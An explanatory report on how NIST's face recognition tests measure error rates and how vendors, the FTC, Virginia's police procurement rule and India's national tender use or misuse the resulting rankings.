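# How vendors and governments use NIST's face recognition rankings

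## What does NIST's face recognition test measure, and what does a rank in it mean?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that develops measurements and standards but does not regulate, runs a continuing public test of face recognition software. Developers from any country may enter for free. NIST measures how often each algorithm makes mistakes on large sets of stored photographs and publishes the results in online tables that rank the entries. Patrick Grother, a scientist at NIST, leads the test. Companies advertise their ranks, and laws, tenders and police forces cite the results as a guide to choosing a system, although NIST endorses no product.

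NIST's face recognition test was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) until 2023, when NIST split it into two programmes. *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, describes the change. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) tests whether software can tell who is in a picture. The Face Analysis Technology Evaluation covers other judgements about a picture, such as a person's age or the quality of the photograph. The procedures for taking part did not change with the name, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a web page last updated in April 2025.

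### How an algorithm gets into the tables

A developer first signs NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021). Companies, research institutes and universities may take part, but not anonymously. The developer writes its algorithm to fit a programming interface that NIST publishes, then encrypts it and sends it as a compiled library, which NIST can run without seeing the source code.

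NIST runs the library on its own computers, against photographs that the developer never sees. Grother (2025), in *NIST’s Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations*, lists these "sequestered datasets" among the features of the test. This secrecy matters because developers cannot train their algorithms on photographs they don't have. NIST then publishes the results online under the participating organisation's name. A participant can withdraw without leaving a record only until NIST receives the submission. After that, the result appears in the tables whether it is good or bad.

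*NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026) reported in October that newcomers to the track for searching large databases must now also reach a minimum accuracy in comparing pairs of photographs.

A rank means little without a date, because the tables change often. In each of the main tracks, a developer may submit again four calendar months after its last entry. *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a set of 2024 NIST slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson, shows how much one company, Rank One Computing of Denver, improved between submissions. Its 2017 algorithm wrongly rejected 28% of pairs showing the same person, and by 2023 the figure was below 0.2% with the same limit on false matches. New developers can also enter near the top, as the little-known American company TrueSight Laboratories did in the search tables in September 2026 (Singal,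 2026, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*).

NIST paused the testing for about a month in August 2025 to renew its computers and bring in new sets of photographs, and planned to reopen on 8 September, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025). Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions* confirms that testing resumed that September, and results have appeared regularly since. Ranks from before and after the pause may be based on different photographs.

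### Two tasks and four error rates

Face recognition software turns each face into a template, a set of numbers that represents its features, and computes a similarity score from two templates. Different algorithms score on different scales. Grother and colleagues give an example in which several algorithms compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from the developer Idemia produced a score of 7,438.78 and one from Paravision produced 0.38308, and both were strong matches. An older algorithm from NEC produced 0.562 and failed to match the photographs. The system's owner sets a threshold, and the software reports a match only if the score is above it.

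The software can do two different jobs. In verification, or 1:1, it compares two images to decide whether they show the same person, as when a traveller's face has to fit the photograph in a passport. In identification, or 1:N, it searches one image against a gallery of N enrolled people. Each job has two error rates:

- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of 1:1 comparisons of different people that wrongly come out as a match.
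- The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of 1:1 comparisons of the same person that wrongly come out as no match.
- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of 1:N searches for someone who is not enrolled that still return a match.
- The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of 1:N searches for an enrolled person that fail to return that person. Some documents give the true positive identification rate (TPIR) instead, which is one minus FNIR.

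Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate (FMR) and raises the false non-match rate (FNMR). Either rate alone is easy to make perfect, since software that accepts everybody has an FNMR of zero. NIST therefore fixes one rate and compares algorithms on the other. By default, its verification tables fix the FMR at one in a million and rank algorithms by their FNMR at that level.

The miss rate for a search depends on three values, and NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), a report on the 1:N track, writes it as FNIR(N, R, T). N is the number of people in the gallery, R is the number of candidates that somebody examines, and T is the score threshold. A search for an enrolled person counts as a miss if that person is not among the top R candidates or scores below T. The report calls a search with T = 0 an investigation, in which the software always returns candidates for a human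 to review. A search with T above 0 is an identification, in which the software returns only candidates who score at least T, and there may be none.

Suppose a search returns eight candidates, with scores of 3.142, 2.998 and so on down to 0.016 (the numbers are from the 2024 slides). An office that reviews up to eight candidates sees all of them, while one that sets the threshold T at 3.0 sees only the first. If the right person is the second candidate, the office that reviews all eight can still find him, but the office using the threshold misses him and sees only a wrong match.

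In investigation mode, a search for someone who isn't in the gallery always returns candidates, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100% by construction and the reviewer has to reject every false match. NIST tried this by placing a photograph of Mei Ngan, one of its staff, in a gallery of 12 million mugshots and searching with a photograph of her sister. Ten algorithms ranked Ngan first, though with a weak score.

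### Why a 1:1 rate is not a 1:N rate

An FMR of one in a million sounds negligible, and for unlocking a phone it may be. Apple gives about that figure for Face ID, which has one owner's face to compare with. A search is a different matter. If the software runs a search as N separate comparisons, each with the same chance of a false match, then for a person who is not in the gallery:

expected false matches = N × FMR

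chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

The second line assumes that the comparisons are independent. With FMR at one in a million, the results are:

| People in the gallery (N) | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 1.6 million | 1.6 | about 80% |
| 12 million | 12 | over 99.99% |

Against a gallery of 12 million faces, then, each search for someone who isn't in the gallery would return about a dozen wrong people. The FMR would have to be about one in 1.2 billion to cut the chance of any false match in a search to 1%. An operator can move towards that rate by raising the threshold, but this also makes the system miss more true matches.

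This is an approximation. Grother and colleagues say that many 1:N algorithms behave like repeated 1:1 comparisons, but that some keep their false alarm rates more stable. Faces are also not independent draws, since relatives resemble one another and FMR varies a great deal between demographic groups. There also seems to be a limit to what a threshold can achieve. Grother reported in 2025 that in mugshot searches the curve of misses against false positives "hits a wall", because some pairs of different people score as high as pairs of the same person. He suggested twins as a possible reason. A buyer who wants to search a gallery still needs 1:N results, from a gallery of roughly the same size, rather than the 1:1 figure.

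### The photographs, and how ranks change with them

NIST does not produce one ranking. It has a separate one for each kind of photograph, and the kinds differ greatly in difficulty.

Visa images are portraits that closely follow an international standard, with the subject facing the camera directly. Border images come from airport immigration lanes, and kiosk images come from the self-service machines that registered travellers use. In its 1:N report of March 2021, NIST describes searching border and kiosk photographs against a gallery of visa-style portraits. The same report covers mugshots, with one image each of 12 million people. It also covers a separate test of ageing on 3 million people, in which the second mugshot may have been taken up to 18 years after the first. NIST also uses profile views, with the head turned by as much as 90 degrees, and webcam pictures from the US southern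 border, which it searches against mugshots. In 2024, Grother used the webcam pictures to correct what he called the misconception that the test contains only high-quality images.

Neurotechnology, a developer that takes part in the test, counted six verification scenarios in October 2026. Most are named after the two kinds of image being compared. For example, VISA-BORDER compares a visa portrait with a border photograph.

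The same algorithm can rank quite differently across these categories. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports one algorithm's ranks in the 1:1 tables of 23 January 2026. It was 131st in BORDER-KIOSK, 146th in BORDER-BORDER and 178th in VISA-BORDER, and 181st where the visa image showed the head turned by 45 degrees or more. Its predecessor had been 289th in VISA-BORDER. The spread is narrower near the top, but an algorithm from ROC (formerly Rank One Computing) still ranged from 4th to 14th in March 2026. By September the leaders had shifted again, as Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*. A claim such as "ranked fourth by NIST" is therefore incomplete without the category and date.

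A rank also doesn't show how far apart two algorithms are. In March 2026 a new entrant, Iris ID, got its best rank, 112th, in BORDER-BORDER. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1* reports an FNMR there of 0.0108, or just over 1%, at an FMR of one in a million. FNMR can't go below 0, so the 111 places above Iris ID span at most 1.08 percentage points. That averages less than a hundredth of a point per place, or about one extra wrong rejection per 10,000 true pairs. A difference that small could matter at a border with millions of crossings, but an office with a few hundred staff wouldn't notice it. The gaps in the search tables are closing too, according to *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, August 2026).

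### Reading the results as NIST's own staff do

The 2024 slides list what the claim "our algorithm is 99.5% accurate" leaves out. If 99.5% is a hit rate in searches, readers also need to know how many candidates counted and how large the database was. If it is the rate of accepting the right person, they need to know the rate of accepting the wrong one. The slides also list speed, the likelihood of an impostor, the harm each kind of error does, and whether the software works equally well across age, race and sex.

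In the same slides, Grother says that a face recognition search will succeed 100% of the time if several conditions hold. The algorithm must be a recent leading one, and the person must be in the database, in a photograph that is not too old. The image must be free of manipulation, and any defects must stay within limits. Even then, he adds caveats for twins, attacks, demographics and the details of the application. Most of the conditions concern the photographs and the database, which a buyer has to supply.

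He is also reluctant to use the word "best". Accuracy, which may differ between small and large galleries, is only one of his criteria, along with the time to make a template, search time, memory and price. The algorithms he compares use between 148 megabytes and 5.6 gigabytes of memory, so some would be unsuitable for a phone or a small camera whatever their rank.

Grother and colleagues call FRTE a technology test, meaning that it runs algorithms offline on stored images. It is cheap and repeatable and scales to millions of faces, so it is a fair way to compare algorithms. It does not cover cases where a camera fails to take a picture, or how people act on the result. An operational test covers both because it uses the real equipment and the real public, but the testers often do not know who is an impostor. Grother listed a guideline for connecting laboratory tests with deployed systems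 among NIST's planned publications in 2025.

### What participants may do with their results

The participation agreement is dated 13 January 2021 and still carries the FRVT name. Its terms appear to still apply, because NIST later said the procedures had stayed the same. A submission has to be stable and fit the test plan, but it "need not be used in a production system" or be on sale, so a company may enter a research prototype. A rank applies only to the submitted library, so a customer has to ask whether the product on offer contains it.

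Once NIST publishes the results, a participant may use them for its own purposes if it gives the address of the test's website and adds a sentence saying that NIST's results "do not constitute an endorsement of any particular system, product, service, or company". NIST makes the same point in its reports and adds that naming a product does not mean it is "necessarily the best available for the purpose". Under the agreement, NIST also does not have to give participants any special consideration in future contracts. The agreement contains no penalty for leaving the sentence out, and it does not require a company that advertises its best category to mention the others.

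## How do vendors turn the results into advertising?

Companies advertise their NIST results in press releases, on their websites and in presentations to customers. Because the rankings differ by category and date, several companies can truthfully claim first place in the same year.

In 2021 the French developer IDEMIA announced that it had come top in NIST's 1:N results of 26 March, which it said established "beyond all doubt" that it had the best identification system on the market. In May the Russian developer NtechLab was advertising that it had the lowest error rates in three categories of the 1:1 test, according to Biometric Update's *NtechLab scores highest biometric matching accuracy rates in three NIST test categories*. In August NEC (2021) announced that its technology "ranked first in the world" in the 1:N results. By 21 November the Chinese company SenseTime had the top overall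 1:N result, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview joins leaders in NIST face biometrics accuracy testing*.

### Choosing a category, a date and a set of rivals

In April 2025, NEC announced that NIST had ranked its technology "the world's most accurate", with an error rate of 0.07% on photographs of 12 million people (NEC, 2025). The company explained in a footnote that this was the miss rate (FNIR) at a false positive rate (FPIR) of 0.3%, in results dated 18 March. So the algorithm failed to find the right person in about 7 of every 10,000 searches for people in the gallery, and it returned a false match in about 30 of every 10,000 searches for people outside it. Readers who see only the headline figure don't learn about the false matches.

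NEC led three of the eight main categories and came second in the other five, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. This was a strong result, but "the world's most accurate" was true only of those three categories.

A vendor's claim to first place depends on the date of the results as much as on the category. In March 2026, NEC (2026) used results from 13 February to claim first place again on the gallery of 12 million, now with an error rate of 0.06%, and counted four first places out of eight. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it was first in "most of the tested scenarios", including a mugshot gallery of the same size. Both claims could be true, because the tables had changed in between. NEC also keeps a web page that lists its first places by year, so customers may still see a rank there after another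 company has overtaken it.

In its August announcement, IDEMIA said it had cut its errors in searches of border photographs against visa portraits by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, but it gave no error rates. Without the starting rate, a reader can't tell how many errors that removed. If the rate had been 0.10%, for example, a 40% cut would prevent four misses in 10,000 searches. The company also called the visa-border category and the large mugshot gallery the two most operationally significant, which is its own judgement, and didn't name the scenarios where it wasn't first. It claimed a place in the "Top Tier in Fairness" for false positives and told customers they could therefore be confident of complying with the world's most demanding AI regulations, although NIST's test doesn't assess legal compliance.

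Vendors can also claim first place by comparing themselves with fewer companies. In September 2025 ROC presented itself as the leading American-made option and the "#1 Western vendor" in 1:1 comparisons of visa and border photographs. It ranked third in the world, behind two non-Western vendors that its charts left out. For searches of kiosk and immigration-lane photographs against 1.6 million people, ROC said it was first among Western vendors but didn't give its world rank. In 1:N identification, where the software applies a threshold, it was second among Western vendors and emphasized its speed, with a search of 12 million records taking 1.45 seconds.

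ROC is not alone in this:

- CyberLink came sixth in the "wild" category, which uses uncontrolled photographs, and advertised first place among vendors based outside China, according to Biometric Update's *New algorithm pushes into biometric accuracy leaders in latest NIST FRVT* (2021).
- Fujitsu came third in the world in an August 2021 test on masked faces and advertised first place among Japanese vendors.
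- Paravision has tended to promote itself as the West's most accurate vendor, as Perala (2024) noted. In March 2024 it was the only Western company in the top five of one 1:1 table, tied with a company from Kazakhstan.

A national ranking can be useful to a buyer. An agency that won't buy Chinese or Russian software needs to know which remaining supplier is most accurate. But "first in the West" could mean second in the world or twentieth, so the buyer also needs the world rank and the error rates.

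Companies without a first place can still advertise their best category. In March 2025, Keyless promoted an 11th place in searches of webcam pictures against 1.6 million mugshots. Innovatrics highlighted its July 2025 results in the webcam and visa-border categories with a chart of "selected" vendors of large identification systems, but did not explain how it had selected them.

### SenseTime's first place and its share listing

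SenseTime reached the top of the 1:N table days after winning approval to list its shares in Hong Kong. Its lead was small in some categories and larger in others. NIST publishes a report card for each algorithm, and one of these compares an N-Tech Lab entry from June 2021 with the leaders in investigation mode. N-Tech Lab ranked 12th on frontal mugshots in a gallery of 1.6 million people. Its miss rate was 0.11%, against 0.09% for SenseTime, a difference of two misses in 10,000 searches. On profile views it ranked 20th, with a miss rate of 8.54% against SenseTime's 5.50%, or about 300 more misses in 10,000 searches.

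It is less clear how far SenseTime used its NIST results to attract investors. Its *Application Proof*, the draft of its listing document, came before the November result. The draft's list of research achievements includes a 2015 win in the ImageNet image recognition contest and more than 70 first prizes in AI competitions, but no NIST rank, although SenseTime already had some. TechNode's *全球权威人脸识别竞赛成绩公布,中国人工智能算法继续领跑世界* (2018) had reported it in third and fourth place, and around the start of 2021 it led two mugshot categories.

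SenseTime described FRVT as "a series of large scale independent evaluations" in the *Glossary of Technical Terms* of its December 2021 prospectus. The glossary is for terms used in the prospectus, so the company presumably referred to the test elsewhere in it. Biometric Update's *SenseTime approved for potential $2B facial recognition IPO in Hong Kong* mentioned both the company's "impressive accuracy" in NIST's tests and its loss of 3.7 billion yuan (about $579 million) in the first half of 2021.

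### Clearview AI

Clearview AI sells face search software to police. An officer uploads a photograph, and the software looks for the same person among billions of images that the company has collected from the web. Clearview was advertising the software's accuracy well before NIST tested it.

In October 2019 Clearview produced a report in which a three-member panel rated its software "100% accurate", and it used the report in a pitch to police in North Miami. Haskins and Mac, reporters at BuzzFeed News, obtained the report through a public records request. The panel members were a former chief judge of New York's highest court, an AI academic and an urban analyst, and none appeared to have expertise in face recognition. Clearview said it had used the same basic method as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group that tested Amazon's software in 2018.

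The ACLU rejected the comparison. It had searched for members of Congress in a database of 25,000 arrest photographs, and the software had returned dozens of false matches. Clearview searched for 834 federal and state lawmakers in its own collection of 2.8 billion web images, which it said included pictures of them, and the panel judged whether the top two results showed the right person. Clearview's test measured how often the software finds someone whose picture is in the collection. The ACLU had measured how often the software returns the wrong person, which a perfect score on Clearview's test doesn't show.

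Hoan Ton-That, Clearview's chief executive, defended the test as harder than the ACLU's because the database was over 100,000 times larger. A larger database does make it harder to rank the right person first, but it doesn't make up for what the test failed to measure. After the ACLU complained, Clearview removed the group's name from its website in January 2020 but continued to say that independent experts had certified its accuracy.

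The company also told police in an FAQ that they would "almost never get a false positive", according to POGO's *Face Recognition Is Far from the Sci-Fi Super-Tool Its Sellers Claim*. In a separate memo, the company advised users to examine results more carefully when the photograph was dark, blurred or taken from a poor angle.

In October 2021 Clearview appeared in NIST's tables for the first time, in the 1:1 test, and the following month it appeared in the 1:N test. It claimed first place in the United States in every category of both. These are the figures that it advertised:

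| Test | Photographs | Accuracy | World rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | Visa | 99.81% | Top five |
| 1:1 | Mugshot | 99.76% | Top five |
| 1:1 | Visa-border | 99.7% | Top five |
| 1:1 | Border | 99.42% | Top five |
| 1:1 | Wild | Not given | Second |
| 1:N, investigation | Mugshot, 12 million | 99.85% | Top ten |
| 1:N, investigation | Visa-border, 1.6 million | 99.86% | Top ten |
| 1:N, investigation | Visa-kiosk | Not given | Second |

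Clearview AI's claim to a top-five 1:1 rank for mugshots in the 28 October results appears to be wrong. Biometric Update's *Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image struggle* found the company 11th in the table of that date. Clearview also credited its "platform" with the results, although Ton-That told Biometric Update that the company was still "in the process of rolling out" the algorithm NIST had tested.

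Critics objected that the 1:1 test covered a feature Clearview doesn't sell, since police use its product to identify unknown people. Techdirt's *Clearview Finally Submits AI For Independent Testing* (2021) made this objection in its headline, and the University of Notre Dame's *Clearview AI finally takes part in a federal accuracy test* summarises a New York Times report that also raised it.

Ton-That gave two reasons for starting with 1:1. When Clearview began its submission, NIST still required developers to pass the 1:1 test before entering the 1:N test, and by the time NIST dropped the rule in August, the company had committed itself. He also said that only the 1:1 test had a breakdown by race. According to NIST's 2019 report on the 1:N track, developers had to show high accuracy in 1:1 first, which supports his first reason. Clearview entered the 1:N test within weeks, so it doesn't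 seem to have been avoiding that test.

The 1:N result supported much of what Clearview had been saying about its algorithm. The algorithm put the right person first in 99.85% of searches for somebody who was enrolled, using photographs the company had never seen and a gallery of 12 million people. It was among the world's ten best in every investigation category. Techdirt was a hostile critic of the company, but its *Clearview's Facial Recognition AI One Of The Best In The Business* said that the result vindicated the chief executive's claim. The article still objected to collecting people's photographs from the web and to the company's claims about solving crimes.

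Clearview AI took its 1:N percentages from investigation mode, which always returns candidates. Those percentages therefore don't show how often the software would suggest an innocent person when the right person isn't in the gallery. The ACLU had asked that question about the 2019 test. Clearview did worse in a version of the test that simulates controlling access to a building, according to a New York Times passage that Techdirt quoted. That version was probably identification mode, where false positives count. Clearview's database held over 10 billion images, more than 800 times the number of people in NIST's largest gallery. A larger gallery contains more people who look alike.

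### The no-endorsement sentence

Some companies omit the no-endorsement sentence that the participation agreement requires. NEC printed it in the notes at the end of its 2021, 2025 and 2026 releases. Innovatrics printed it under its chart, with "the U.S. Government" in place of NIST. The sentence does not appear in IDEMIA's August 2026 announcement, on ROC's page or in either of Clearview's 2021 releases.

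There is no sign that NIST objected in any of these cases. The sentence might not change many readers' minds when it sits in a footnote below a headline about first place. Some readers do take the test for official approval. Biometric Update's *Yitu Technology ranks first in NIST global facial recognition benchmark test* said in 2017 that FRVT "serves as the official guideline for U.S. government purchases", and TechNode repeated this almost word for word a year later. The similar wording suggests a common source, perhaps a press release. NIST's participation agreement doesn't support calling FRVT an official purchasing guideline.

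### The case against IntelliVision

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that acts against deceptive advertising, has used NIST's tables to challenge a company's claims. In December 2024 it announced a complaint against IntelliVision, a Californian company whose face recognition software is used in home security systems and smart-home touch panels. IntelliVision had told trade customers that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. It had also advertised that the software had "zero gender or racial bias", was trained on millions of faces, and could not be fooled by a photograph or video.

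IntelliVision submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023, so its results were public. The FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* pointed out that none of the algorithms was among the 100 best by false non-match rate (FNMR) on 19 December 2023. It also used NIST's figures to show that the company's error rates differed by sex and region of birth. On the training claim, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision had used images of only about 100,000 people and had created variants of those images.

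IntelliVision had compared itself with the market, and a rank is good evidence about that comparison. A rank outside the top hundred doesn't prove that software is bad, though, since the gaps between places can be tiny. Andrew Ferguson, one of the five commissioners, fully supported the part of the case about the market comparison. He was more careful about bias, and said in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that he was not voting to define it as unequal error rates. He still held IntelliVision responsible, because a reasonable customer could read "zero bias" as a promise of equal error rates and the company had not explained what else it meant.

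The FTC commissioners voted 5–0 to accept a settlement and made the order final in January 2025. The order bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting its accuracy or its performance across sexes, ethnicities and skin tones. The company must have competent and reliable testing to support any claim about effectiveness, accuracy or lack of bias. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $51,744, according to the FTC announcement of the complaint. Because the case settled, no court reviewed the FTC's use of a NIST rank.

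The tables that companies use in their advertising can therefore also serve as evidence against them. Poor results stay public, and anyone can compare an advertisement with the table for the same date, as Biometric Update did with Clearview's mugshot rank. This comparison works best against false claims about the whole market. A claim such as "first among Western vendors" may be accurate and still leave out most of what a buyer needs to know, and the IntelliVision case did not address selective claims of that kind. The tables are also less useful for checking a company that has never entered the test, because it has no results to compare with its claims.

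## How do laws and public buyers use the results?

Some public buyers refuse to consider companies that haven't taken NIST's test, because they have no results to compare. Buyers can also set a minimum score or award points according to rank. A law governing police in the US state of Virginia from 2022 until July 2026 required both participation in the test and a minimum score. India used the test in a tender for a national police system but set no minimum score, and neither government used rank.

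### Virginia's rule

In 2021 Virginia banned local and campus police from using face recognition unless a statute expressly allowed it. Legislators soon had second thoughts, partly because of murder cases in which they thought the software might have helped, and in April 2022 they replaced the ban. The new act, the Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022), let police use face recognition for 14 purposes, such as identifying a suspect, a crime victim or a missing person. It left the choice of software to the state's purchasing office, the Division of Purchases and Supply, which could approve a product only under these conditions:

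- NIST had evaluated it in FRVT.
- Its algorithm had achieved at least 98% true positives on "one or more datasets relevant to the application" in a NIST report.
- The algorithm had shown "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender.

Approved vendors also had to supply NIST results every year to show that they still complied.

The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) turned these conditions into working rules. The department's purchasing office sent it to police chiefs and sheriffs on 30 June 2025. It required more datasets than the act did. An algorithm had to score 98% on at least five datasets in NIST's 1:1 test, or on three in the 1:N test. The approved list names individual submissions to NIST, such as idemia-010 and idemia-011. It had 15 algorithms in August 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept launches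 facial recognition program under strict oversight*. A force could ask the office to review an unlisted algorithm, unless state policy barred the vendor from contracts.

Like NIST, the department added that a place on its list was not an endorsement. It also told each force to confirm with its vendor that the algorithm in use was the one that had met the threshold. This was sensible because NIST calls the entries "algorithm prototypes", and companies don't have to sell the algorithms they submit.

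A list of exact versions works only if police forces know which version they are running, and Virginia State Police records suggest that this could be difficult to check. The force had a system from DataWorks Plus, a South Carolina company, that used algorithms from Rank One Computing and updated them automatically during routine maintenance. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) lists the algorithm the force reported as RankOne-014 in 2022, RankOne-01 in 2023 and RankOne-015 in 2024, although the software version was 2.4.4 in both 2023 and 2024. "RankOne-01" may be a misprint.

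### What the 98 percent measured

The 1:1 and 1:N routes to approval measured different things. In the 1:1 tables, the fixed false match rate stops an algorithm from reaching 98% by accepting everybody. The 1:N figures came from investigation mode (R = 1, T = 0), so they show only how often a search for an enrolled person ranked that person first. Searches for people who aren't in the gallery still return someone, but they don't affect these figures.

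Suppose a police force makes 1,000 searches, and the person it wants is in the gallery in 600 of them. With T = 0, the first candidates would be as follows:

| True positive rate | Right person first | Wrong person first, right person enrolled | Wrong person first, right person not enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 588 | 12 | 400 |
| 99.9% | about 599 | about 1 | 400 |

Raising the minimum from 98% to 99.9% would remove about 11 of the 412 wrong candidates. The other 400 or so come from searches the rule didn't cover. A threshold would remove many of them, and a careful examiner should reject the rest, but the act required no threshold and set no limit on false positives.

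The 1:1 route limited false matches, but police mostly need 1:N searches. The act defined face recognition as comparing faces "for the purpose of identification", yet an algorithm could qualify under the directive without any 1:N result. The rule also didn't mention gallery size. The approved list includes an algorithm from Clearview AI, whose collection of billions of web images is far larger than NIST's largest gallery.

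The 98% requirement was easy to meet with good photographs. The Iris ID algorithm that ranked only 112th in BORDER-BORDER in March 2026 would have passed in that category, because it accepted about 98.9% of true pairs. Difficult photographs could make the requirement hard to meet. Even SenseTime's leading 2021 algorithm would have failed with profile views, because it missed 5.50% of those searches.

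The choice of datasets therefore mattered as much as the percentage. NIST's search tables had eight main categories in spring 2025, so an algorithm could fall below 98% in five of them and still qualify. The directive repeated the act's requirement for a dataset relevant to the application but didn't identify which datasets were relevant to police work.

A minimum score does have an advantage over a rank. An algorithm that passes will keep passing when competitors submit better ones, unless NIST changes the photographs. The rule would also have kept out badly outdated software, such as Rank One's 2017 algorithm, which had a 28% error rate.

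Neither the act nor the directive set a numerical limit for the demographic condition, defined "minimal", or specified whether the word referred to misses or false matches. An algorithm can find enrolled people equally well in every group and still produce many more false matches in one group than in another. 1:N figures at T = 0 can't show this difference.

In training material titled *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council described a stricter rule than the one legislators had passed. It told prosecutors and police that the software needed 98% true positives "across all demographic groups". This rule would have been easier to enforce, because an algorithm scoring 99% overall but 97% for one group would clearly fail, whereas under the act somebody had to decide whether that two-point gap was minimal.

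The act and the directive also kept the name FRVT, which NIST dropped in 2023. This seems to have made no practical difference, since the purchasing office was still approving algorithms under the old name in 2025.

### Arguments for and against the rule

The Security Industry Association, a trade group, welcomed the act in *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) as the first state law to require NIST testing of police face recognition. It called FRVT the world standard for independent comparison and said the federal government relies on it where accuracy matters for national security. It also argued that the investigation tests suit police work because they use photographs of varying quality and galleries of up to 12 million images, as large as any police force is likely to have.

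The association is right that an independent test is better evidence than a vendor's own claims. But it conceded that the test was "not currently configured to establish or certify an accuracy standard". NIST measured the error rates, and Virginia decided which were acceptable. A state may reasonably do this, but neither the act nor the directive explains why Virginia set the minimum at 98% rather than 95% or 99.5%.

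Supporters could also cite the act's other safeguards. Police could not use a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause for a warrant, although a match was admissible as evidence that someone was innocent. The State Police had to write a model policy that included procedures for a second examiner to confirm the first results. These provisions partly address the objection about false positives, since an investigator needs other evidence before an arrest. They also make the outcome depend on examiners, whose skill FRVT doesn't measure.

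Dacey Gilligan, then a law student, objected in *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway* (Georgetown Law Technology Review) that even 98% accuracy "could still cause many misidentifications". In Florida, for example, she wrote that errors in 0.1% of identifications might expose eight people a month to a wrongful investigation. That implies about 8,000 identifications a month.

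Her example doesn't follow from the 98% rule. The remaining 2% is the share of enrolled people the software fails to find, and the share of candidates who are innocent could be far higher or lower. But she was right that the rule could allow many misidentifications, because it didn't limit them in searches.

Gilligan also argued that people of colour have more contact with the police and are therefore more likely to be the subject of a search. If so, they would suffer more of the errors even if the software worked equally well for everyone, and an accuracy requirement can't correct that. Gilligan wanted the governor to require more research into how local agencies could use the technology fairly across different groups before allowing it.

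### How the rule ended

Virginia gathered almost no evidence on whether the rule worked. The legislature had asked the Department of Criminal Justice Services to report by November 2025 on police use of face recognition, including its accuracy across demographic groups. The agency found that no police department had reported using it in 2023 or 2024, so it had nothing to analyse and made no recommendations.

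The department then surveyed 199 local and campus forces to find out why. Of the 154 that gave usable answers, three said they had used the technology. Two had not reported it because of ongoing investigations, and the third hadn't known it had to. The forces that had never considered face recognition most often gave lack of money as a reason, and many had never thought about it. Only eight mentioned difficulty complying with the state's model policy or its reporting guide.

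The State Police didn't use it either. Their *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report* (2025) records no searches that year and confirms that the force gave up its system in March 2024. One local force, in Bristol, started a programme in June 2025, a year before the law expired.

The legislature let the act expire on 1 July 2026. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, as it stood on 17 July, shows that the 2021 ban again applies to campus police. The contents page of the code's *Police and Public Order* shows the same change for local police. Good NIST results no longer help a vendor sell to either group, because the police would first need a new statute that expressly mentions face recognition.

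The 2021 ban never covered the State Police. Their rules, in the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, came entirely from the 2022 act and had the same expiry date. So the State Police appear to have lost the NIST requirement without coming under the ban.

### India's national tender

In July 2019 India's National Crime Records Bureau invited bids for a system that would let police nationwide search for criminals, missing people and unidentified bodies. Its *Request For Proposal To procure National Automated Facial Recognition System (AFRS)* listed participation in FRVT after 2016 as only a "desirable" criterion, but the scoring gave it more weight than that word suggests.

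Bidders could earn up to 100 marks for general functionality, including 20 for taking part in NIST's tests in 2018 or earlier, and needed 70 to reach a live demonstration. A company that had never entered a NIST test therefore needed 70 of the remaining 80. Another 30 marks depended on past projects, with more marks for larger databases. A newcomer could therefore be eliminated before anyone had tried its software, although the evaluation committee could change the weights. Entry to FRVT was free, but a company that entered after reading the tender was too late to earn those 20 marks.

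For bidders who passed this stage, the NIST marks counted for much less. General functionality made up 40% of the technical score, which made up 70% of the total, so the 20 marks were worth 20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 5.6 points out of 100. According to the tender, these marks were for participation, so the lowest-ranked company in NIST's table could apparently earn as many as the highest-ranked.

The live demonstration had 60% of the technical score. The bureau planned to give bidders a million or more of its own photographs and have them search with still images and video. For still images, the accuracy mark for each search was:

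accuracy mark = 0.7 × 3 / position of the right person

Ranking the right person first earned 2.1 marks, and ranking them second earned only 1.05. This test improved on a NIST result by using Indian police photographs and the system that the bidder would actually supply. However, it shared a weakness with Virginia's rule, because the scoring formulas rewarded finding the right person quickly and high on the list but deducted nothing for false matches when that person was absent.

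Indian companies at a meeting for prospective bidders objected to the preference for companies that had taken part in FRVT, according to Biometric Update's *Agency criticized for blocking Indian firms from national biometric facial recognition system*. They also objected to conditions such as an annual turnover of at least one billion rupees (about $15 million) and three earlier installations with a million faces each. Some argued that the bureau should give priority to the best algorithm.

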